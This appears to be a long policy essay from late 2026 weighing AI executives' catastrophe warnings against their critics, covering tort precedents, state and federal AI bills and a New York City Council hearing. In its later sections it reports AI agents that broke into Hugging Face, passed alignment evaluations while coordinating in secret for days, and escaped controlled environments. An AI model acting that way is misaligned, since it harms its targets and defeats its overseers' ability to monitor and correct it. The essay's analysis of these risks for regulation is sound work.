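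*Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) describes a post on X in which Zuckerberg explained his reasoning. He argued that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. He said Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait, and he called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice". He also said that companies could make AI safer by spending most of their computing power on products for people and less on racing towards AI that improves itself, and that Meta had already committed to this.

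Commercial incentives work best when the customer suffers the harm. In early August, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, one of Meta's models attacked a real company during a test run by the security firm Irregular, and Meta's customers had no particular reason to mind. Liability is supposed to cover such cases, but it takes effect late. That same month, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled the public about the harm its social networks could do to children. The settlement doesn't prove the claims, but if they were true, neither customers nor the threat of lawsuits stopped Meta from misleading the public while the harm was happening.

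His other reason is competition with China. In an essay published in August, he argued that any policy delaying American models, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead. Meta's own experience casts doubt on this. It delayed Muse for months, and in October Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that its newest models had reached the frontier, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Delaying every American company at once would be a harder test of that lead, though, because no American rival would be keeping the country ahead in the meantime.

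### Huang on alarm

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips that other developers use, so a duty to show safety would affect it mostly through its customers. Of the three, he rejects the warnings most broadly. He told CBS in September that there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Taken literally, that contradicts Coxon, whose deadline was the end of the decade, but not Hubinger, whose deadline is 2036. But in July Huang had called the whole idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense".

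Some of Huang's reasons for rejecting the warnings are stronger than his 0% estimate. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate of at least 10% was "not grounded on science" and that the track record of people predicting doom was "literally horrible". Hinton had already called figures like his a "wild guess". But Huang's 0% has no better scientific basis, and it's a much bolder claim because it leaves no room for error.

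Huang also thinks the warnings do damage. He told Klein they could put young people off going to university, and Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang has a problem with "AI will end the world" narratives* reports his view that they discourage investment in the systems that would make AI safer. The warnings may discourage some investment, but money is still coming in.

Huang's main legal argument is that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not hypothetical harm. He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced, according to Hong (2026), in *Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*. Car regulation is a serious alternative to requiring proof of safety. American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, without needing prior approval, and the regulator tests cars already on sale and can force a recall. The system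 depends on crashes killing only a few people at a time and leaving evidence, and on being able to recall the cars.

Huang wants courts and regulators to apply existing laws before legislators write new ones, and he suspects that the companies asking for new rules want relief from the old ones. That suspicion doesn't fit Amodei, who said two months later that obeying new AI laws shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits.

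He has called safety "paramount". In late September, Nvidia launched software to keep AI agents within the limits people set, and said it could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. In 2023 he said that "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop." It isn't clear whether he meant this as a requirement or a prediction. If he meant it as a requirement, he was asking for a restriction that existing law doesn't place on developers.

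### Companies that say little

Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected the idea of slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. The engineer's objection is about who would control the technology, and it would make sense whether or not he thinks the danger is small.

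The companies themselves say less. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Alibaba rarely discussed extreme risks and that DeepSeek's founder hardly spoke in public. Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without permission, so its silence doesn't show what its staff believe. One DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, mainly because of its effect on jobs. In October 2025, the chief executive of Z.ai signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Such a ban would put the burden of proof on developers more firmly than anything Amodei has proposed.

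Chinese state media treat the American warnings as a trick. *China Daily* compared the proposed slowdown to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's essay also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) adds that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares.

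Yet Beijing shares part of the worry, even though it distrusts the Americans giving the warning. On the day of the *China Daily* editorial, a Chinese standards body said in a new safety framework that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", and that people should monitor whether it might escape their control.

### What the dissenters stand to lose

The dissenters have commercial interests too, as the people giving warnings do. The figures below come from Forlini, Observer and NDTV Profit.

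| Who | Commercial interest in rejecting the warnings | What might pull the other way |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models | He held the same view at Meta, before AMI existed |
| Zuckerberg | Meta plans $145 billion of capital spending in 2026 and sells Muse subscriptions at $20 or $100 a month | A serious accident would hurt a company that sells to the public |
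| Huang | Nvidia sells fewer chips if its customers train less | Defending against rogue agents also takes chips |
| DeepSeek | It is close to raising $12 billion, and its following depends on open models | Unknown |

Nvidia is also one of AMI's investors, so LeCun and Huang aren't entirely independent of each other. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and LeCun's is the weakest, since a duty on frontier developers wouldn't apply to AMI for now.

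### A rival's admission

The companies that warn of catastrophe have come close to conceding to legislators that proof of safety should be required. According to The Indian Express, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told a New York City Council hearing on 5 October that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that developers shouldn't train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control.

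Representatives of Google and Meta testified at the same hearing, but Dwyer's testimony binds only OpenAI, because a company's statement counts as an admission only by that company. The rule is sensible here because a rich developer could otherwise impose expensive duties on poorer rivals just by making an admission.

CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September Zuckerberg and Huang joined Altman, Amodei, Musk and Pichai in signing a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord includes no concession about extinction risk, but a law requiring outside audits would hold these companies to something they had already agreed to, whatever their leaders think of Hubinger's warnings.

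### What a silent company should know

Other people's warnings can count against a company that gave none, if they show what it should have known. The leading American case is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel breathed asbestos dust for 33 years while installing insulation in shipyards and refineries, and he developed asbestosis and then a fatal cancer. He sued the manufacturers, who said that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before the 1960s.

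The Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for his widow. It held every manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, so the law presumes that a manufacturer knows the scientific literature. A manufacturer must also test its product, and the more dangerous the product may be, the more research it must do. The court said a manufacturer may not wait for others "to sound the hue and cry". None of these companies had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

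Disagreement among experts didn't help the asbestos manufacturers. A 1940s survey of shipyard pipe coverers found only three cases of asbestosis among more than a thousand workers, but the disease takes decades to develop and some of the workers had been in the trade for only a few years. AI developers who point to a clean safety record may have the same problem, because the systems that worry Hubinger don't exist yet.

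Under this reasoning, Meta couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know about OpenAI's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If one of Meta's agents later escaped in the same way and did harm, the victims could use that report to show what Meta should have known. But a court would first have to treat an AI model as a product, or apply the same standard of knowledge in a negligence case.

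*Borel* lets the warners' incident reports and test results count against all developers, but it gives much less weight to their p(doom) estimates, because courts hold companies to what is known. Borel's lawyers could show that doctors had been describing asbestosis for decades. In California, where most of the current AI suits are, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991) limits a manufacturer's strict duty to warn to risks that the "generally recognized and prevailing" best science had revealed. Surveys of AI researchers show that Hubinger's 10% estimate isn't generally recognised.

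### When a whole industry is careless

A dissenting company might also say that it does what other developers do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic answer. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two barges. Other tugs on the route had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio. Their owner argued that tug companies didn't generally supply radios.

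Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is normally a good guide to reasonable care, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts decide what care requires.

The case applies well to the summer's break-ins. Developers can already keep test agents off the live internet, and one whose agents escaped couldn't excuse itself by showing that its rivals' agents had escaped too. The case applies poorly to superintelligence, because the radio sets were cheap and worked, while nobody has a device for showing that a superintelligent system is safe. The forecast was also better than a p(doom), because sailors could check the weather service's forecasts against the weather every day.

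Advocates could point out that waiting in port is always an option, but a court would weigh its cost. Hand later gave a formula in another barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the company would have to take any precaution that removed the risk for less than $1 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the limit is $1 million, so the company and its critics would still be arguing about the estimate.

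Both cases also apply only after somebody has been hurt. Under them, a dissenting company may have to pay later, but they don't stop it from going ahead.

### Rules that follow the hazard

Only legislation can make every developer show safety first, and legislation doesn't normally depend on which developers have admitted a danger. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer kept asking the company that wanted to sell it for better evidence. Congress nevertheless changed the rules for every drug company in 1962. Until then, a company could normally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Since then, the FDA has had to approve the drug first, and the company has had to prove that it works. Makers of unrelated drugs, such as painkillers and antibiotics,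 also had to comply.

Drug companies couldn't fairly complain that they were being punished for another company's mistake. The law existed because any new drug might do harm nobody had noticed. The same reasoning applies to Meta. Forlini reports that Vals, an independent testing company, ranked Meta's Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. If skill at hacking makes a model dangerous, Meta's leading model is dangerous, whatever Zuckerberg says about catastrophe.

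Thalidomide had already injured people when Congress acted, so the comparison with AI is weaker for the risk of extinction than for hacking. A legislature needs its own evidence of a hazard, and the insiders' statements are only part of that evidence.

A law is also more useful when some developers reject the warnings. Forlini describes a voluntary slowdown as only as strong as its weakest link, and a social media user she quotes said that a single defection "breaks the entire strategy" because everyone else would have to speed up again. That is too pessimistic if the others hold firm. Suppose five developers each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe when careless and 2% when careful. The total risk is about 41% if all five are careless, about 17% if only one is, and just under 10% if none are. A pact among four developers therefore achieves most of the possible reduction, but a law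 that binds the fifth would remove nearly half of the remaining risk. If the four speed up again, only the law reduces the risk.

### Who pays

Smaller companies could still object that a rule based on Anthropic's fears would cost them more than it costs Anthropic. The usual reply is to apply the duty only to models above a certain level of capability, which would exempt a small company with a modest model. Such a threshold also answers much of the worry about regulatory capture.

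A model's capability is a better trigger for requiring proof of safety than its training cost. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. If the accusation is true, a company can acquire some of a frontier model's abilities without spending what a frontier model costs to train, and a threshold based on cost would miss it. But a company doesn't know how capable its model is until it has trained and tested it, so even companies whose models fall below a capability threshold would have to run some tests.

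Advocates add that a company whose system is safe should find this easier to show. This is partly true because its tests will find no misbehaviour, but the company still has to pay for them. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes 3,000 tests with no misbehaviour, which would cost $150,000 at an invented price of $50 each. Showing the same for 1 in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 tests and $15 million, even if the system is safe. The level of proof a legislature requires therefore matters more to small companies than whether it requires proof at all.

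Open-model companies have the strongest complaint. OpenAI can argue that a dangerous ability is acceptable because the company monitors how customers use the model, refuses some requests and can withdraw the model. A company that has published its weights can't do any of this, and users can train the safeguards away. It would have to show that the model can't do serious harm even in hostile hands, so a closed model could pass where an equally capable open one would fail. This unequal treatment reflects a real difference in risk, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

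Keeping models closed doesn't remove the danger, though. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report of a hacker who attacked as many as 100 organisations with AI agents that included DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that outside researchers can examine open models and help improve their safety. A regulator could count that scrutiny as evidence in a company's favour. If the duty to prove safety stopped only open models, it would leave the most powerful AI with the few companies that had asked for the rule, as the DeepSeek engineer feared. A legislature should count that as a drawback even if it passes the law.

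### How far the disagreement lowers the warnings' weight

Several of the famous dissenters aren't disputing the danger, so the disagreement weakens the warnings less than the number of dissenters suggests. Zuckerberg mainly disputes the remedy, and the DeepSeek engineer objects to the motives and power of the companies proposing it. Neither objection gives a legislator much reason to change her estimate of the risk.

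Huang disputes the danger, but he would be expected to whether or not it is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would dismiss the warnings 99% of the time if the danger were imaginary and 90% of the time if it were real. If an insider's warning had persuaded a legislator that there was a 39% chance the danger was real, Huang's dismissal should lower that estimate to about 37%. He also has no special access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models.

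LeCun deserves more weight, since he knows the field as well as anyone and has said the same thing for years under different employers. If he would dismiss the danger 80% of the time when it was imaginary and 40% of the time when it was real, his dissent alone should lower her estimate from 39% to about 24%, a large drop for one person's opinion. But he has been repeating a settled view, which makes it less likely that he would have spoken up if the evidence had changed.

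LeCun's argument bears mostly on timing. If she gives him an even chance of being right about language models, and thinks nothing else could produce a superintelligence by 2036, Hubinger's 10% over the decade would fall to 5%. That is still 50 times the risk to one worker that the Supreme Court thought a reasonable person might call significant. The argument wouldn't change her view of what happens if LeCun's own approach works. AMI would then be building the kind of system the duty is meant for, and LeCun would have to show that it was safe.

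## How legislators have used executives' warnings

American legislators have been quoting AI executives' warnings since at least 2023. When Sam Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him his own 2015 statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then shifted the subject from human survival to jobs, suggesting that Altman might have had those in mind. He called the effect on jobs "my biggest nightmare" and asked Altman what his was.

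Altman's reply, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), was about jobs. He expected a significant impact on employment, described GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature", and predicted that the jobs of the future would be better. He neither accepted nor corrected the suggestion that his warning about human existence had been about employment. The next witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, also talked about jobs.

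Gary Marcus, the third witness, then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the joint statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

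Blumenthal used Altman's statement, one of the most alarming on record from the head of a leading developer, to ask about something else. He did not ask whether Altman still believed it or how likely he thought it was. Altman told an interviewer in October 2025 that he did still believe it.

Altman's opening statement was more useful to advocates than the quotation. He suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. An applicant for a licence normally has to make its own case, so his proposal came close to requiring companies to show safety before developing such a model as well as before releasing it. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, as in a clinical trial. Senators from both parties broadly agreed that AI needed regulation but reached no firm conclusions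 about how to do it, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023).

### What the states enacted

California's legislature went further the following year with SB 1047. The bill's drafters warned in its findings, the section stating the facts behind the bill, that AI without proper human control could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They did not name any executive or give a probability, although the heads of three leading developers had by then signed the statement on extinction.

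The bill's first draft, from February 2024, came close to affirmative safety. Before training a large model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. A developer that couldn't make one could still train the model, but only with extra safeguards. Legislators later dropped this step. The version they passed would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have carried a burden of production, but the burden of persuasion would have stayed with the state, because the attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court.

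Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cites tobacco and oil companies that withheld evidence of harm, and it recommends more transparency. On that view, legislators should be more concerned with what companies know but don't publish than with what their executives say in interviews.

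SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows this advice. Its findings refer to the academics' report and to developers' own practice of publishing safety frameworks, and partly justify the law on the grounds that some developers publish too little. A large developer must now publish its framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that the model is safe.

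New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. In both states, the legislature voted to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor stopped the prohibition from becoming law, and only a duty to publish and report survived.

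### Executives quoted in a bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar them from deploying the systems without taking part. The bill sets no score that a model must reach. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

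Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has made far more use of executives' words. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which opens with two pages of quotations. The first group supports a finding that industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Six of the ten people in that group, including Musk, Amodei, Jeff Bezos and the chief executive of Ford, are quoted for predictions about jobs and automation. Hassabis is quoted on how big the AI revolution will be, and Larry Ellison on surveillance. The entry on Zuckerberg describes a data centre he is building in Louisiana and contains no warning.

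The only probability of extinction in the bill is Hinton's 10 to 20%, and Hinton had left Google three years earlier. By March 2026 Amodei had estimated 25% and Musk 20%, so Sanders could have quoted chief executives instead. He was evidently more interested in work and wealth, as Blumenthal had been.

The second group of quotations supports a finding that company heads have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses". Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders reported both conditions accurately. But the bill would stop construction in the United States first and ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The two men's statements support an international agreement better than they support the bill's approach.

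Under the moratorium, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release to ensure they are "safe and effective", a phrase also used in American drug law. Those laws would also have to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the wealth, keep electricity bills down and create union jobs. The moratorium does little to reward developers for producing evidence of safety, because even one with perfect evidence would have to wait for all of these laws.

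### Holding companies to their promises

Sanders changed his approach after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 10 August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoting their companies' safety policies and telling them to "stand by your words." Sanders (2026) noted that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to scale up its models outstripped its safety procedures. Meta had written in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk if it couldn't reduce that risk, and OpenAI had made a similar commitment.

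A company's promise to stop development is more useful to legislators than an executive's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, which nobody can verify. Anyone can see whether a company has stopped, but it is harder to decide when the promise applies. Meta's commitment applies only if Meta itself has assessed a model as being at the critical level. Sanders simply declared that AI had reached "a critical threshold" and cited the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to digital nuclear weapons. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge he was quoting, so part of his complaint was about a promise that no longer existed. Companies can withdraw such promises whenever they like, which is a good argument for putting them into law.

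Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". Sanders argued that if company leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), Casar described a technology that a few billionaires "admit puts countless lives at risk".

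This is the simplest political version of the argument from insiders' warnings, and it overstates what the insiders said. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged specific break-ins by specific models, which is evidence of poor control but not an acknowledgement that they are losing control of AI in general. Casar's version is easier to defend, since several leaders have said that the technology could kill people.

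The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, regardless of any evidence a developer offered. For other advanced AI, it would pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. They would also need a federal charter and have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. For these systems, the burden of proof would fall on developers, because a company that failed to convince the department couldn't release its model. How heavy that burden would be depends on rules that haven't been written yet.

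Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction.

The scope of the bill depends on how it defines superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar have described in two ways. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that existing models already fit the broader description.

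The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological or chemical weapons and the ability to deceive people. Anthropic told investors in October that its best models could meaningfully help with such weapons. On a strict reading, the ban might cover models already on sale, although Casar promised that nobody was coming to take away people's ChatGPT.

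Some company employees endorsed the bill, which gave its sponsors new statements to quote. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought the outcome could be wonderful or terrible and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, predicted that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his group joined the lawsuit to freeze frontier development.

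The table compares these federal bills with the two from California.

| Bill | Company leaders cited | What a developer would have to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | None | Take reasonable care, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None by name; the findings cite developers' published safety frameworks | Disclose and report | In force |
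| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | None | Submit to government testing before deployment | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Musk, Amodei, Hassabis, Altman, Suleyman and others, mostly on jobs and on slowing down | Stop building data centres until Congress requires approval before release | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Company leaders in general, in the sponsors' publicity, on losing control | Never build superintelligence, and get approval before releasing other advanced AI | Not passed |

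Bills that relied more on executives' statements demanded more of developers and had less chance of passing. The quotations didn't necessarily hurt their chances. Sanders wanted a drastic law and needed evidence strong enough to justify it, while the California legislators sought votes and a governor's signature for a modest bill.

### What findings are worth in court

A finding in a bill that hasn't passed has no legal force. The data-centre bill opens with "Congress finds", but so far the findings are only Sanders's. Once a legislature enacts a finding, judges take it seriously but can still examine whether the evidence supports it.

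Two Supreme Court cases about rents in Washington show that courts respect a legislature's declarations about public conditions but can still question them. After the First World War, Congress declared a housing emergency there and capped rents. In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), Justice Holmes upheld the law and wrote that such a declaration deserves great respect but doesn't settle the matter. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), a landlord argued that the emergency had ended. Holmes wrote that a court can't ignore an obvious mistake when a law is valid only if the declared facts are true, and the Court sent the case back for evidence.

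Legislators don't need to make findings for most business regulation. Courts uphold an ordinary economic law if a legislator could rationally have thought it would help, and in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) the Supreme Court said that speculation without evidence is enough. Congress could therefore license AI developers without citing executives' warnings.

Legislative findings matter more when a law's challenger can claim a constitutional right. A developer might argue that publishing a model is a form of speech, and some judges might agree. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), cable companies argued that a law requiring them to carry local television channels violated their freedom of speech. The Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, which included years of hearings, and upheld the law by five votes to four. Executives' statements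 would be useful evidence in a similar case. They would be most useful against the company whose executive had made them, especially under oath, because the company would have to argue that its own witness had been unreasonable.

Courts would also check that the evidence supports the rule's stated purpose. Six predictions about jobs do not help justify a restriction that Congress defends as a way to prevent extinction.

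### The New York City hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022, to consider a package of AI bills. The schedule included 14 panels with dozens of speakers. Meta agreed in late September to attend, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin. Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena, and CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported that the city was taking legal action.

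Three former insiders testified. Coxon, who came voluntarily, said that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. This was a stronger claim than his resignation post, which gave no probability. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses.

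Kokotajlo told the council that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and still coordinated in secret for days before the company found out. He said the field is more like psychology than engineering, because developers train their systems and don't really design them. He thought the industry was therefore unusually likely to believe that it had solved a problem when it had only "applied some duct tape that will fall off later". If he's right, a developer could pass its own safety tests and submit the results to a regulator in good faith, but the results would be little evidence of safety. Legislators who want proof of safety would also have to ask how often the tests miss problems.

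Menin asked Turner how to weigh safety against the race with China. He answered that misaligned AI was a potential adversary too, "everyone's adversary, including our own", and might one day be more powerful than China.

The companies appeared next, represented by specialists in policy and safety testing. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, they were Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team; Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations; Shane Cahill of Meta; and Alice Friend of Google. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that they testified under oath. Menin told them she wanted to hear how each would "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario".

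Dwyer said she didn't know. She added that even a 1% chance was unacceptable, and that OpenAI shouldn't train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can control it. Menin called her answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer stood by it and said the commitment to safety was what mattered.

None of the other three gave a figure. Menin concluded that "no company here" could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, and called the answers "troubling at best". She also had trouble getting a direct answer about who would be liable if a model caused deaths or serious financial harm. Friend said Google had long held that anything illegal without AI is still illegal with it, and she supported a "comprehensive" federal framework.

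Dwyer's answer deserved a better reception. She declined to estimate the risk but put the most OpenAI would tolerate somewhere below 1%. She placed the burden of proof on the developer, before training, and set a standard that sounds well above "more likely than not". Wasil and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2024, but wanted a regulator to set the acceptable level of risk and judge the evidence. Dwyer didn't say who would decide whether a case was extremely strong.

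Taken literally, her rule might have stopped OpenAI that week, because a company that can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20% seems to lack an extremely strong case for anything. She could fairly answer that Menin had asked about the worst case for AI as a whole, including future systems and other companies' models, and that OpenAI could make a strong case for its next model without estimating that wider risk. Nobody on the council appears to have asked her to make the case for a particular model. That would have been a better question than the one about percentages, because she could have answered it with test results.

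Menin also asked about a remark Altman had made to Politico, published the day before, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. According to Dugan, who covered the hearing for the *Wall Street Journal*, Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Her two answers are compatible if "bad things" are much less serious than catastrophes. But a legislator would want to know which risks OpenAI considers unacceptable, and an executive's remark to a journalist is a poor source for that.

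The council was considering ten bills, a package Menin hoped would become a national model. Some would protect whistleblowers and let them receive a share of any fines, create a kill switch run by the city, or require companies to disclose information about their AI tools. The bill closest to affirmative safety would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city. New York City could probably enforce that rule on systems used within its borders, but Dwyer's standard would apply to training, which the city can't easily supervise in another state.

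### The Security Council and the White House

On 23 September, a few hours after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. They said they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, Scripps News reported. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States can veto them. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

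Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to KSAT, rather than treating the executives' warnings as admissions. At the UN he described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he proposed calling all AI superintelligence because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Sanders wants to define superintelligence in law and prohibit it, but under Trump's proposed name the word would cover every chatbot.

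Six days after the briefing, Altman and Amodei were among the six company heads who signed the voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. CityNews reports that the accord opened the door to future regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and does not require companies to show an outsider that their systems are safe before going ahead.

Three of the signatories, Altman, Amodei and Musk, had called for a slowdown that month. By signing, they let the President cite an agreement with the people who had warned of the danger. The text was weak, but the alternative was probably no text, so it would be unfair to blame them, and Amodei went on to ask for binding rules in November. But legislators who oppose regulation can now quote the accord as easily as Sanders quotes the warnings.

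### Warnings, incidents and votes

The order of events suggests that the summer's break-ins did more than the warnings to produce bills. In May 2023, before any AI agent had attacked anyone, the heads of three leading developers endorsed a statement on extinction, and Congress passed nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Within days Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. He proposed it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post.

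Ten House members from both parties also cited incidents in September, when they urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders's publicity quoted messages that the OpenAI agents had sent each other, such as "We should obey collective". The incidents supported his case for a ban independently of the executives' promises and predictions, which had been available for years.

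The warnings did change what people talked about. Because of Coxon and Hubinger, Menin opened her questioning of the companies with what had been a specialist's question. Likely presidential candidates rushed out plans to regulate AI. Public pressure may also have helped draw new commitments from the companies, including Dwyer's. This attention matters because it can lead to laws later. It's hard to separate the effects of the September warnings from those of the July break-in, because each made people take the other more seriously.

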